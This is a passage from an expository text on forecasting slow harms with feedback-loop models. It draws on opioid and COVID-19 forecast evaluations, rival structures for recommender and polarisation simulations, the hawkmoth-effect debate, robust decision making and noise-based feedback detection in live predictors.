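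The range of projected totals is too wide to be a strong test of the model. Lim and colleagues projected between 543,000 and 842,000 deaths from 2020 to 2032, and about 409,000 people had died by the end of 2025. The final total will be within the range if deaths average between about 19,000 and about 62,000 a year from 2026. The projection would therefore hold whether annual deaths stayed at their 2025 level, fell by half or rose by a third.

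The researchers also tested the model by calibrating it on data up to 2012 and predicting the years to 2020. The model's 95% intervals contained 72% of the actual data points, so points fell outside them more than five times as often as they should have. This result probably still overstates the model's predictive ability, because its designers already knew about the rise of fentanyl when they chose its structure.

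A model can influence policy without forecasting numbers well. *Reducing opioid use disorder and overdose deaths in the United States* (Stringfellow, Lim and colleagues, 2022) used SOURCE to compare 11 strategies. In the model, wider access to naloxone and less exposure to strong fentanyl reduced deaths the most and the fastest. Both slightly increased the number of people with an addiction, because more of them survived overdoses. Helping people stay in remission reduced both deaths and addiction.

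Eggers, Krishnamurti and Fischhoff (2026), in *Applied behavioral and decision sciences*, write that SOURCE informed the FDA's decision to allow the sale of naloxone without a prescription. Eggers helped build the model while at the FDA, so this is an insider's account, not a formal agency evaluation. They do not show that the FDA would have decided differently without the model. They call the forecast of a peak and decline "qualitatively" correct, which is fair. The FDA unit that provided such decision support has not operated since April 2025.

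### COVID-19 forecasts

Opioid forecasts can be checked against only one national outcome a year. During the COVID-19 pandemic, dozens of teams published new forecasts every week, so researchers could compare many more predictions with what happened.

*Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* (Friedman, Liu and colleagues, 2021) screened 386 models and found seven that covered many countries and had dated copies of their forecasts. For forecasts made in October 2020, the median error in total deaths was 1.0% after one week and 26.9% after 12 weeks. The models had more difficulty predicting peaks. When a peak in daily deaths was eight weeks away, the predicted date was typically off by 29 days. The evaluators work at the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, whose own model was among the more accurate, but they published their code and data.

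These percentages make the forecasts look better than they were, because the totals include deaths that had already happened. If a country has had 200,000 deaths and a model predicts 40,000 more, but only 20,000 follow, the forecast of new deaths is double the true number, while the predicted total is only 9% too high.

Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022), in *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, studied which model features were associated with accuracy. They collected 490,210 forecasts made by 61 models between April 2020 and March 2021, covering weekly deaths in the US and its individual states and territories. On average, the forecasts became 8% less accurate with each extra week ahead. If that compounds, the error doubles about every nine weeks.

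For the first month or so, models that fitted curves or used machine learning generally predicted better than ordinary compartmental models. Beyond four or five weeks, the compartmental models generally did better. Rahmandad and colleagues suggest that flexible models can fit past data very closely but have little to constrain their longer-range forecasts, whereas a compartmental model rules out many impossible futures, such as people dying of the disease without having caught it.

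Compartmental models with state resetting were the most accurate group at both short and long range. The modeller resets the state by correcting the simulated stocks with recent data before forecasting. A simulation that started in March may have drifted by October, and without a reset, any error in its number of infected people would carry into every later week. The comparison does not prove that resetting caused the greater accuracy, since more skilled teams may also have been more likely to use it.

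A very simple rule, which predicted that weekly deaths would stay at their latest level, also beat many of the models. Rahmandad and colleagues think it did well because of a balancing loop. When deaths rise, people become cautious and governments impose restrictions, so infections fall. Once deaths fall too, people relax and infections rise again. The loop keeps pulling the epidemic towards the point where each infected person infects one other and deaths stay steady.

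To test this idea, they built a small model called SEIRb. It has four stocks in each state: people who are susceptible, exposed, infectious, or removed by recovery or death. The rate of transmission depends on how dangerous the disease seems:

β = β₀ · w / (1 + α · f′)^γ

Here β is the transmission rate, β₀ is its level when nobody perceives risk, and w adjusts for the weather. Perceived risk f′ follows the recent death rate with a lag, and α and γ set how strongly people react to it.

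Suppose each infected person would infect three others if nobody took precautions, γ is 1 and the weather has no effect. When α · f′ reaches 2, transmission falls to a third, so each person infects one other and cases stop growing. If perceived risk then halves, α · f′ falls to 1 and each person infects 1.5 others, which starts a new wave. Because perceived risk lags behind deaths, people are late both to take precautions and to drop them, so the epidemic overshoots in both directions, as enrolment did in the rent-support office with out-of-date records.

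Rahmandad and colleagues calibrated SEIRb separately for each of 46 weekly forecast dates, using only the deaths and cases reported by then. In forecasts more than five weeks ahead, it was the second most accurate of all the models. It also beat the median of all the models' forecasts, which is usually more accurate than a typical model. They then removed one feature at a time. Without the behavioural loop, SEIRb did worse than most individual models. Without state resetting, it was less accurate at short range but not beyond about eight weeks.

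This is the clearest evidence here that a feedback loop can improve long-range forecasts, because the two versions of the model differed only in the loop. But SEIRb never made a forecast in real time. Its designers already knew that the epidemic had come in waves, and they acknowledge that this probably helped them. Their test also ended before vaccines and the Delta variant had much effect. Even the best models did not increase their advantage over the constant forecast beyond 12 weeks.

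Modellers who add behaviour to an epidemic model still have to choose what form the feedback loop should take. In *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data* (2025), Nicolò Gozzi, Nicola Perra and Alessandro Vespignani compared three versions in nine places during the first wave. One took changes in contact from mobile-phone mobility data, one moved people into a separate compartment when they became cautious, and one used a formula to reduce transmission as deaths rose. No version was best everywhere. The compartment version often matched or beat the mobility version, although it used less data on people's behaviour.

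Very few teams published year-ahead COVID-19 forecasts and later checked them. Bowie and Friston (2025), in *Dynamic causal models in infectious disease epidemiology*, did so for the United Kingdom, using a compartmental model that includes people's responses to the epidemic. They report that earlier forecasts of deaths were too low by a factor of two, while those for the year to autumn 2024 were within about 20%.

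Their own tables complicate both statements. In 2022 they forecast 330,957 deaths by October 2023, but the actual number was 229,765. For the final year, they forecast 14,940 registered deaths and 14,023 occurred, an error of only 7%. But that forecast included a late change to one parameter, the effectiveness of contact tracing, from 29% to 25%. Without the change, the model gave 9,857 deaths, 30% too low. Because such a small adjustment raises the forecast by half, one accurate year is weak evidence that the next will be accurate.

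Bowie and Friston also reran the model from earlier dates. Given data only up to autumn 2020, it predicted total deaths a year later to within 3.3% of the actual figure. However, the researchers had selected the model's structure using data up to 2023, so these reruns were not real forecasts. Forecasts that six institutions published in October 2020 for high-income countries had an average error of 32% after three months, whereas the rerun for the UK had an error of 3.1%. The countries and models differ, but hindsight may explain much of the gap. Even with hindsight, the reruns from 2021 and 2022 were wrong about total confirmed cases by 50% and 64% after a year, as new variants spread and people changed their behaviour.

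### From epidemics to platforms

Epidemic modellers had frequent counts of the harm they wanted to predict, knew the sequence of states people move through, and could regularly correct the stocks in their models. The table compares their position with that of someone modelling a lender or a recommender.

| | COVID-19 | Lender | Recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of the harm | Deaths, daily or weekly | Missed payments and defaults, monthly | Departures daily, but narrowed tastes or lower wellbeing rarely |
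| Known states | Susceptible, exposed, infectious, removed | Applicant, borrower, repaid, defaulted | User or former user, but no agreed stages for a change in taste |
| Correction from data | Weekly | Monthly for borrowers, rarely for people it refused | Daily for active users, rarely for tastes |

A platform's logs are much more detailed than anything a health agency collects, but they mostly record how people respond to what the recommender shows them. The recommender therefore partly determines which tastes a user has any chance to reveal, whereas forecasters did not decide whose deaths officials would count. To reset a model's stock of tastes, a platform would need a separate measurement, such as regular surveys or a random sample of recommendations.

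Even good measurements would be of limited help in predicting harm from a recommender, which may take years to appear. In SEIRb, resetting the stocks improved forecasts for only about eight weeks. Beyond that, accuracy depended more on the behavioural loop, in which people could see the death toll on the news and decide to stay at home. A platform may have only a weak version of this loop, because a listener whose choices have slowly narrowed has no such figure to react to and may not notice the change. If so, a modeller who copied the epidemic loop would wrongly predict that the harm limits itself.

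New variants made many COVID-19 forecasts inaccurate. Changes to a recommender could do the same to forecasts of its effects, and a company may make several a year. The company's own modellers know the date and content of each change, which epidemiologists did not know for new variants. Outside researchers usually know neither, and no forecast can include changes that the company has not yet planned.

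Slow harms also make it difficult to learn which models work. Rahmandad and colleagues compared SEIRb's forecasts with 46,116 outcomes from about a year of the pandemic, and they think reliable conclusions about accuracy require thousands of outcomes. If a platform measured a slow harm once a year in 53 regions, it would have only 530 after ten years. Many of those would be correlated because the same recommender serves every region.

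## Rival model structures that fit the same past

When outcomes are scarce, several model structures can fit the record equally well and still imply very different futures. Suppose that extreme diet videos make up 1% of viewing on a platform, and that their share is growing at a continuous rate of 20% a month. Three modellers agree on the reinforcing loop behind the growth, in which more viewing leads to more recommendations and so to more viewing. They disagree about what will slow it down:

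unlimited growth: dx/dt = 0.2 · x

20% ceiling: dx/dt = 0.2 · x · (20 − x)/19

delayed correction: dx/dt = x · (0.2 − 0.04 · (x₆ − 1))

Here x is the share of viewing in per cent, t is time in months, and x₆ is the share six months earlier. The ceiling model assumes that only some people will ever watch such videos, so growth slows as the share approaches 20%. The delayed-correction model assumes that the company ranks the videos lower as their share rises above 1%, but uses figures that are six months old. The share is steady at 1% before month 0.

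| Month | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited growth | 1.0% | 1.8% | 3.3% | 11% | 37% | Over 100% |
| 20% ceiling | 1.0% | 1.8% | 3.1% | 7.9% | 14% | 18% |
| Delayed correction | 1.0% | 1.8% | 3.3% | 8.8% | 9.0% | 3.5% |

At month 6 the three results are within 0.2 percentage points of one another. By month 18 they are 37%, 14% and 9%. By month 24 the videos are near their ceiling in one model and almost back to their month 6 level in another. Unlimited growth would pass 100% of viewing soon after month 23, so something must slow it before then, but the modeller cannot tell from this what will slow it or when.

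### Why more calibration does not settle it

Calibration makes the models even harder to tell apart, because each modeller adjusts the parameters to fit the same data. If the ceiling model is true, an unlimited-growth model recalibrated to 19% a month matches it to within 2% throughout the first six months. A holiday or a news story could easily change the share by more than that. Yet by month 18 the unlimited-growth model gives a share of 31%, more than twice the true figure.

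The height of the ceiling also barely affects the early data. With the same initial growth, the share at month 6 is 3.0% with a ceiling of 10% and 3.2% with a ceiling of 50%. At month 18, the shares are about 9% and 22%, respectively.

Even perfect data on the first six months would not help with the delayed correction, because it has not begun by then. *Parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models with endogenous societal risk-response* found the same problem in simulated epidemics. Before the first wave, modellers could not accurately estimate how strongly people react to a disease, even with enough data and a sound model structure. People react late, so the early data contain almost no trace of their reaction. In the video example, the modeller would learn more by asking the company how it ranks videos than by measuring their share more precisely.

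Real forecasts showed a similar pattern in 2020. Friedman and colleagues found that COVID-19 models gave largely similar forecasts for that summer but diverged again for the autumn and winter, probably because they were built on different assumptions about seasonal effects. Agreement on the summer was no evidence that the winter forecasts were accurate.

An error range calculated from one model structure can be far too narrow. If the modeller who believes in unlimited growth puts the growth rate between 19% and 21% a month, the range at month 18 is 31% to 44%, which contains neither of the other models' results. Turner, in *Model laboratories*, a guide to experiments with simulation models, recommends varying uncertain numbers over about twice the range that statistics or judgement suggest. Doubling the range of growth rates widens the forecast to between 26% and 52%, which still contains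 neither result. The interval around the ten-year opioid projection was also too narrow, because it left out the possibility that drugs would keep getting deadlier after 2020.

A modeller could make the ceiling uncertain too, and a high enough ceiling would produce something close to unlimited growth. But no ceiling makes the share fall, as the delayed correction does. To produce a fall, the modeller has to think of the loop and write an equation for it.

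### Simulated recommenders with opposite results

Researchers who simulate recommenders have reached conflicting conclusions about filter bubbles, in which users see an ever narrower range of content that matches their existing interests. *Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021) compares four such simulations, whose first authors are Chaney, Mansoury, Jiang and Aridor.

| Team | Finding | What the team compared |
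|---|---|---|
| Chaney | Feedback makes users' behaviour too similar | Items chosen by pairs of users |
| Mansoury | Feedback strengthens the bias towards popular items and away from a minority's interests | Users' tastes with their own initial tastes, and men's tastes with women's |
| Jiang | Users' own behaviour causes the narrowing, and the recommender changes its speed | One user's interests over time |
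| Aridor | A recommender can prevent narrowing that would happen without it | One user's successive choices |

The two teams that attributed narrowing to users had built that cause into their models. In Jiang's simulation, people like an item more each time they interact with it. In Aridor's, people differ in how much they dislike risk, and trying one item changes what they expect of others. The other two simulations contain no such biases. That might explain the disagreement, but Winecoff and colleagues point out that the simulations also define items, users' choices and narrowing differently, so nobody can tell which difference matters.

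Part of the conflict may only be apparent. Aridor's team also measured how similar users were to one another and, like Chaney's, found that recommendations made them more alike. A recommender could therefore broaden what each person consumes while making different people's consumption more similar. Barlacchi and colleagues also found this pattern with some algorithms.

Winecoff and colleagues discovered how much the choice of measure matters when they tried to replicate Chaney's results. Chaney's team paired each user with the most similar other user and divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. They then compared this overlap with the overlap under an ideal recommender with access to everyone's true tastes. They chose the pairs using the algorithm's current estimate of tastes, which changes with each retraining. Winecoff's team at first assumed that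 the pairs should depend on true tastes, which stay fixed.

The two versions differed by one line out of hundreds. With Chaney's pairs, every recommender made users more alike than the ideal one did, but with pairs based on true tastes, two standard types made users less alike than the ideal one did. The results were averages over 400 runs, so chance does not explain the reversal.

Suppose Ann and Ben love jazz, while Cat and Dan love folk. An ideal recommender gives each person ten tracks. Two people with the same taste have five tracks in common out of the 15 different ones they receive, an overlap of 33%. A poor recommender wrongly matches Ann with Cat and Ben with Dan, and gives both people in each pair the same ten tracks.

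| Pairs based on | Ideal recommender | Poor recommender |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm's estimate of tastes | 33% | 100% |
| True tastes | 33% | 0% |

Whether the poor recommender makes people more alike depends on whom one compares. Comparing people whom the algorithm treats alike shows whether it makes them more similar. It is also reasonable to compare people with the same true tastes, but this partly measures how well the algorithm serves them, because a good recommender will suggest many of the same things to them.

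The changed line did not affect what any simulated user saw or chose, only how the researchers measured it. The replication therefore shows that modellers need to agree on how to measure the outcome before they can find out whether their structures produce different futures. It is not itself a case of two structures doing so. Chaney's paper described its methods in detail, but replicating it and one other simulation still took Winecoff's team months.

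Even with a shared measure, two simulations can reach opposite results without either being wrong. Winecoff and colleagues distinguish models of a particular place from models built to isolate a cause. In the 1950s, American army engineers built a hydraulic model of San Francisco Bay, calibrated it with measurements from the bay, and used it to judge a proposed dam. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation resembles no real city, but it shows that a preference about one's neighbours can be enough to divide a neighbourhood. Most simulations of filter bubbles are closer to Schelling's. They can show that a recommender could narrow people's interests under one set of assumptions and broaden them under another, but a forecast requires knowing which assumptions are closer to the real platform.

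Winecoff's group did the replications while developing T-RECS, an open-source tool for building such simulations from shared parts. In *Studying the societal impact of recommender systems using simulation*, Lucherini, Sun and colleagues hope that T-RECS will make studies easier to reproduce and compare. With shared code, a researcher could replace one rule for users' behaviour and keep the rest the same, which the four filter-bubble studies did not allow.

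### People who are drawn to, or repelled by, opposing views

Models of political opinion provide a clearer example of rival structures. Many people fear that personalised feeds increase polarisation, the division of a population into groups with increasingly opposed opinions. *The complex link between filter bubbles and opinion polarization* (Keijzer and Mäs, 2022) shows that models can predict that personalisation will increase or reduce polarisation, depending on how they represent people's reactions to views unlike their own. Mäs and Bischofberger had compared these two kinds of model in 2015.

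In a reinforcement model, people exchange arguments. Someone who talks to like-minded people hears new arguments for their own side and becomes more extreme, while talking to opponents makes them more moderate. Personalisation increases like-minded contact and therefore polarisation. In a rejection model, people move towards opinions fairly close to their own and away from very distant ones. Personalisation then reduces polarisation because it keeps opponents apart. Over time, even the most extreme users become more moderate as they talk to people slightly less extreme than themselves.

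In a simple example, opinions run from −1 to 1, and a user starts at 0.50. The user has ten conversations, each able to shift their opinion by 0.02. With a personalised feed, nine conversations are with like-minded people and one is with an opponent. Without personalisation, there are five of each. In the rejection model, suppose the like-minded people's opinions average 0.50, so their influences cancel out.

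| | Personalised feed | Unpersonalised feed |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement model | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Rejection model | 0.52 | 0.60 |

A company that trusted the reinforcement model would show people more opposing views, but if the rejection model were true, this would make those people more extreme. In the terms Turner takes from Sterman, this is policy sensitivity, where changing an assumption reverses the effect of a decision. It is more serious than numerical sensitivity, where only the size of the effect changes.

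Keijzer and Mäs consider the evidence on how people react online inconclusive. In one field experiment they cite, people who saw content far from their own views became more extreme, which fits rejection. In another, people exposed to the other side came to dislike it less, but their opinions did not change. Both reactions may occur, in different people or on different topics, so a mixture of the two models is plausible. Without measurements, though, there are too many possible mixtures to choose from. Experiments on live platforms could narrow the choice.

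A model's predictions can also depend on how many people each message reaches. Most opinion models assume that people talk one to one, whereas a social media post reaches many followers at once. In a well-known model by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, switching to one-to-many communication splits the population into more groups with different opinions, even though one post to ten followers seems equivalent to ten conversations.

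Keijzer and Mäs also warn against concluding that an algorithm is harmless because its measured effect is small. One study found that Facebook's algorithm increased exposure to like-minded content less than users' own choices did. In some opinion models, a slight increase in an already high level of like-minded contact is enough to tip the population into polarisation. The warning is fair, but it does not show that a real platform is near such a tipping point. Without an estimate of where that point is, the same argument would make any effect look dangerous.

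Changing the parameter values within a single model structure can also change which pattern appears. In *Effect of collaborative-filtering-based recommendation algorithms on opinion polarization*, Bellina, Castellano and colleagues (2023) analysed a model with three possible outcomes: disorder, consensus, or a split into groups that each focus on one item. They found a region between disorder and the split where recommendations are personal but do not create filter bubbles. The model also reproduced the behaviour of Last.fm users well, but a modeller cannot infer from a good match on one music site which outcome to expect on another platform, or after the site changes its algorithm.

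Some intuitive balancing loops may turn out to be weak. *Recommender Systems Issue Polarization in Social Networks* reports simulations in which personalisation slightly increased polarisation even though the users weighed new evidence rationally. Giving the users a taste for novelty did not significantly reduce the polarisation, though a modeller might have expected boredom to drive them out of their bubbles.

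### Can a very small error ruin a forecast?

The structures so far differ in an obvious way, such as whether opponents repel each other. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, argue that even a tiny structural error can make a forecast misleading. Their example is a pond of fast-breeding fish. If x is the number of fish as a share of the most the pond can hold, the modeller's equation and the true one are:

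model: next week's x = 4x(1 − x)

truth: next week's x = 0.9 · 4x(1 − x) + 0.32 · x(1 − 2x² + x³)

From the same starting point, the two equations differ by at most 0.005 (0.5% of the pond's capacity) after one week. But the model is chaotic, so a small difference roughly doubles each week on average, and each week adds a new one. In the table, both equations start at 30% of capacity.

| Week | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
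|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 30% | 99% | 9% | 87% | 45% | 4% |
| Truth | 30% | 99% | 10% | 90% | 35% | 35% |

Forecasters deal with sensitivity to small errors in the starting point, the "butterfly effect", by running the model from many slightly different starting points and counting how often each result occurs, which gives them probabilities. Frigg and colleagues tried this with 1,024 starting points. After four weeks the model's probabilities were close to the true ones, but after eight weeks there was almost no overlap, so a forecaster would have been confident about events that did not happen and dismissed those that did.

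They repeated the exercise from 2,048 situations. At eight weeks, the model's probabilities were roughly right in only about a quarter of them, and in almost half they were about as misleading as in the original example. A real forecaster does not know the true equation and so cannot tell the good cases from the bad.

Even the four-week forecasts, which looked accurate, led to heavy losses when Frigg and colleagues simulated casinos that used them to set odds. The gamblers had no extra information and followed simple rules, such as always betting on outcomes within a certain range of probabilities. Most of the casinos lost their £1 million after a few rounds, and none lasted more than 40. A casino lost most when it offered long odds on an outcome to which its model wrongly gave a very low probability.

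One remedy was to stop offering very long odds. In the example where seven of nine gamblers had made large profits, the casino treated every event as having at least a 5% chance, which left two winners. A minimum of 20% left none. The resulting numbers no longer add to 1, so they are not probabilities, and Frigg and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how a decision-maker should use them. The idea is still sensible for forecasts of slow harm. A modeller who doubts the model's structure should not report that an outcome is nearly impossible just because the model almost never produces it.

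Frigg and colleagues call the effect of a small structural error the hawkmoth effect. They argue that it is probably common in nonlinear models, and that anyone who uses such a model for prediction should have to show that the model is immune. Their general argument relies on structural stability, a property of systems whose paths change only slightly when their equations change slightly. Mathematicians have proved that many systems lack this property, but Frigg and colleagues concede that they have no rigorous proof that probability forecasts go wrong for such systems.

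In *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017), Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg reply that lacking structural stability is much less serious than it sounds. A system lacks it if even one of the countless models close to it behaves in a qualitatively different way, and the difference need not be large. The solar system is structurally unstable, yet astronomers predict it very well. The theorems also don't apply to the fish equation, because they require each state to have only one possible predecessor. In the model, a pond that is 84% full could have been 30% or 70% full the week before.

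Nabergall and colleagues also question whether the two fish equations are really close. Any bounded function, however strange, can be added to a model with a weight small enough that the next step barely changes, so it is unsurprising that some supposedly nearby model behaves very differently. The fish example would be worrying only if real modellers tended to make this kind of error, and Nabergall and colleagues see no reason to think they do.

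Nabergall and colleagues describe their own evidence as mixed. Most small changes to climate models have little effect on the patterns those models produce, but some have a large effect. A week or more before Hurricane Sandy reached New York in 2012, the main European weather model predicted that it would come ashore there, while a similar American model predicted that it would go out to sea. They conclude that scientists have to examine the evidence for each model and each decision.

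Goodwin and Winsberg (2016), in *Missing the Forest for the Fish*, treat the original case as an argument by analogy and defend distinctions that limit how far it applies to climate models. Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reject the criticisms, but claim only that if a model is structurally unstable, structural error limits its ability to produce useful probabilities. In 2014 Frigg and colleagues had also accepted that the severity of the problem depends on how detailed the prediction is. Even in the pond example, one can safely predict that the number of fish will stay between zero and the maximum.

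For most of these slow harms, Nabergall and colleagues seem closer to the truth. In the diet-video example, leaving out an effect that never changes the monthly growth rate by more than 0.1 percentage points changes the forecast share at month 18 by less than 2% of its value. This holds whether growth is unlimited or has a ceiling, because these equations do not keep doubling small errors. The forecasts of 37% and 14% differ because one model lacks an entire balancing loop, which is a large omission that looks small only in the early data.

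### Policies that hold up across models

A modeller who cannot identify the right structure can still test a policy in all the plausible ones. Steven Bankes, of the American research organisation RAND, called this exploratory modelling in the 1990s. The modeller does many runs under different assumptions to map what could happen, without treating any run as the forecast. Robert Lempert and others at RAND developed this into robust decision making, in which analysts look for conditions that would make a proposed policy fail, then change the policy to cope with them. They aim for a policy that does acceptably well in all the models, even if another policy would do better in one of them.

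Suppose the platform in the example could either rank diet videos lower from the start, cutting their initial growth rate from 20% a month to 10%, or remove half of them at month 12. The table shows diet videos' share of viewing at month 18.

| Policy | Unlimited growth | 20% ceiling | Delayed correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 37% | 14% | 9% |
| Halve the initial growth rate | 6% | 5% | 4% |
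| Remove half at month 12 | 18% | 9% | 5% |

Early action gives the lowest share in every model, so the company can choose it without knowing which model is right. The outcome is also more predictable under early action, with forecasts much closer together, between 4% and 6%, because differences between the models have less effect when growth is slower.

But the ranking of the policies depends on when the share is measured. With the delayed correction, removing half of the videos leaves their share at nearly 6% by month 24, compared with 3.5% if the company does nothing. The removal lowers the figures that the company later uses to rank the videos, so the company's correction weakens. Halving the growth rate leaves the share at 3.9% at month 24, also slightly higher than doing nothing. It still seems better than doing nothing, because it lowers the average share over the two years from 5.9%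 to about 2.8%. A modeller should therefore test a policy against several measures of harm as well as several structures.

The comparison also leaves out the downsides of each policy. If ranking the videos lower meant hiding good advice about food, a company might reasonably wait, particularly if it thought unlimited growth unlikely. Exploratory modelling shows where that choice depends on a disputed assumption, but not how likely the assumption is to be true.

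Exploratory modelling can compare models with different feedback loops, whereas FairSense varies the settings of one model. Exploratory modelling still covers only the loops that somebody has thought of. Frigg and colleagues object similarly to averaging over all possible models, because nobody can define that set or say how much weight each model deserves, and the models people build may not include the true one. A policy that works in three models has therefore been shown to be robust only to the differences between those three.

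Modellers can also be tempted to optimise too finely. Thompson and Smith, in *Escape from model land*, argue that decisions are more robust when they rest on the best estimates of real-world quantities than on what is optimal inside an imperfect simulation. In the ceiling model, for example, one could calculate the exact week in which ranking the videos lower brings the greatest benefit with the fewest drawbacks, but that date would mean little if the ceiling did not exist.

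It is hard to show that robust policies lead to better results in practice, because nobody observes what the rejected policies would have done. The evidence for combined forecasts is more direct.

### Combining models during the pandemic

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub asked several teams, each with its own model structure, to project the course of the pandemic months ahead under the same assumptions. Between February 2021 and November 2022, it published 14 rounds of projections, each from four to nine teams. Most rounds had four scenarios, which combined two possibilities for each of two uncertain factors, such as vaccine uptake and a variant's infectiousness. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) compared the projections with what happened.

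Averaging the ranges from rival models can hide their disagreement. For the diet videos at month 18, suppose that one modeller assumes unlimited growth and another assumes a ceiling, and that each is unsure whether growth starts at 19% or 21% a month. The first modeller's range is 31% to 44%, and the second's is 13% to 15%. Averaging the ends of these ranges gives 22% to 29%, which lies outside both. Averaging the probabilities instead leaves half of the probability in each range, which preserves the disagreement.

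From its fourth round onwards, the hub mainly combined its models by averaging their probabilities after leaving out the highest and lowest values. Howerton and colleagues explain that averaging the models' ranges makes sense if each model is an imperfect copy of the same forecast, but that the hub's models were more like different hypotheses about the world. The hub's method did better than averaging the ranges, as one would expect when model structures differ.

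The table shows how often the actual outcome fell within a projection's 95% interval.

| Weekly outcome | Combined projection | Typical single model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 79% | 40% |
| Hospital admissions | 80% | 42% |
| Deaths | 78% | 42% |

For cases, the outcome fell outside the typical single model's interval 60% of the time and outside the combined projection's interval 21% of the time. Both figures should have been 5%. Howerton and colleagues also ranked the projections by a score that rewards narrow intervals and penalises those that miss. The combined projection ranked in the top three in 39 of 42 comparisons, but first in only 19. Its advantage was reliability, since different single models did well in different rounds and nobody could have known in advance which to choose.

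These comparisons cover only the scenarios that turned out closest to reality, and only the weeks before an unexpected variant took over. Together, these weeks make up 31% of all the weeks projected. The restriction is reasonable because a model should not be penalized for correctly working out the consequences of a false assumption. But health officials reading the projections at the time did not know which scenario would turn out closest. Unexpected variants arrived after 22 weeks on average, so even a perfect set of models would often have become outdated within six months.

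The combined projection was also not very good at predicting turning points. It correctly identified whether an outcome was rising, flat or falling 43% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. It identified only 24% of the increases. A change of direction is often what a modeller of slow harm most needs to predict.

In one round, the teams received the same assumptions about how long immunity lasts on average and the minimum protection that remains, but they still had to decide how protection declines in between, for example quickly at first or steadily. Some models were very sensitive to this structural choice, and the teams' projections differed widely. If the hub had commissioned only one model, its projection would have looked more certain than it was, because nobody would have seen the disagreement.

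### When every model omits the same loop

Combining models cannot remove an error that they all share. Suppose that each of n models has a shared error and an independent error of its own. The typical error of their average is then:

error² = shared² + own²/n

If the error shared by all the models and the independent error in each model are both typically 10 units, a single model's total error is about 14. Averaging ten models reduces it to about 10.5, and averaging a thousand reduces it only to about 10. The spread among the models reflects only their independent errors, so someone who used it to estimate the error of a ten-model average would expect about 3. Adding more models of the same kind would lower that estimate but barely reduce the actual error.

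The hub seems to have had this problem with the Delta variant in 2021. Its scenarios covered roughly the right range for how infectious Delta was, but the combined projection performed worst in this period, missing both the timing and the size of the wave. Howerton and colleagues suggest this happened because protection from vaccines faded faster than expected, Delta differed from earlier variants in ways besides infectiousness, and people changed their behaviour when cases were low in early summer. Averaging the projections could not correct for factors that most teams had misjudged.

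Other forecasts often left out behaviour too. According to *Implicit feedback policies for COVID-19*, only one of the models used to forecast COVID-19 deaths explicitly assumed that policy would change as the pandemic got worse. Rahmandad and colleagues describe a model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation that did something like this, switching restrictions on or off when projected daily deaths passed eight per million people. Some other good models used a cruder substitute, such as assuming that each infected person would eventually infect about one other. Without its behavioural loop, SEIRb's long-range forecasts were worse than most, so averaging several models that lacked such a loop would probably have left much of the error.

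To protect against this, organisers could choose models that contain different loops, not just models built by different teams. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* describes standard software that infectious disease researchers can now use to set up such projects. A similar project for recommenders would at least require the teams to agree on a scenario, a starting point and a measure of harm, which the filter-bubble studies did not do. But finding out which models did well would require regular data on the harm, which platforms seldom collect or publish.

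The organisers would also have to look for feedback loops that no team had included. For example, neither users nor producers can leave in the retraining simulations built from shopping and listening records. Ten more such simulations might agree closely on how concentrated demand will become, but none could show producers quitting and their audiences leaving with them. A rough model that allows departures would add more to the group than another refined model of the same kind.

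## Measuring feedback in systems that are running

A modeller who adds a missing feedback loop still has to decide how strong it is, and many of the models described so far rely on guesses. A company with a live system can sometimes measure the loop's strength instead, by changing the system slightly and recording what follows. Past records alone are rarely enough, because a borrower with a high predicted risk this month will probably have a high predicted risk next month too, whether or not the prediction had any effect.

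### Adding noise to live predictions

Suppose a search engine uses a model to predict which results are news, and the model treats a high click rate as a sign of news. The engine features the highest-scoring results, which then get more clicks and score even higher. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2014) proposes a test that can detect such feedback even when nobody knows how the model's predictions influence its later ones.

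They define feedback as the difference between a model's next prediction and the one it would have made if it had never released any predictions. Switching the model off would reveal this, but other software may depend on it. Their method leaves the model on:

1. Calculate each prediction as usual and draw a small random number for it.
2. Release the prediction with the random number added, and keep a record of both.
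3. In the next period, use the original predictions to estimate what the new ones would normally be, and subtract that estimate.
4. Check whether what remains rises or falls with the random numbers.

The random numbers have nothing to do with clicks, seasons or trends. If they show up in the next predictions, they can only have got there through the world's reaction to the released ones. In the simplest case, where the reaction is proportional to the prediction, its strength is:

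β = covariance of next prediction and noise / variance of noise

Here β is the loop gain over one period. If adding 0.1 to a prediction raises the next one by 0.03 on average, the gain is 0.3. The margin of error depends on how much the predictions vary for other reasons:

standard error of β ≈ s / (σ × √n)

In this formula, s is the standard deviation of the next predictions, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and n is the number of predictions. With 50,000 predictions, an s of 1 and a σ of 0.1, the standard error is about 0.045, so a gain of 0.05 could not be reliably distinguished from zero. If the third step removes enough ordinary variation to cut s to 0.3, the standard error falls to 0.013 and the same gain can be detected.

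The noise can be small enough that users hardly notice it. In their pilot, Wager and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the log-odds scale, which typically moves a prediction of 50% by about 2.5 percentage points. The pilot used a real search-engine classifier, but with artificial feedback rather than feedback measured in the live system. The researchers altered historical logs according to about half a dozen rules, simulated five periods and recovered the rough shape of the feedback they had added.

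The method also misses feedback through retraining, because it holds the model's weights fixed and detects only feedback through the data about each item, such as its click rate. If developers retrain one model on everyone's data, noise added to one prediction slightly changes the predictions for everybody, and the effects of thousands of independent changes largely cancel out. A company could look for a retraining loop by training separate models for many regions and adding the same noise to every prediction within a region, but it would then have only one observation per region.

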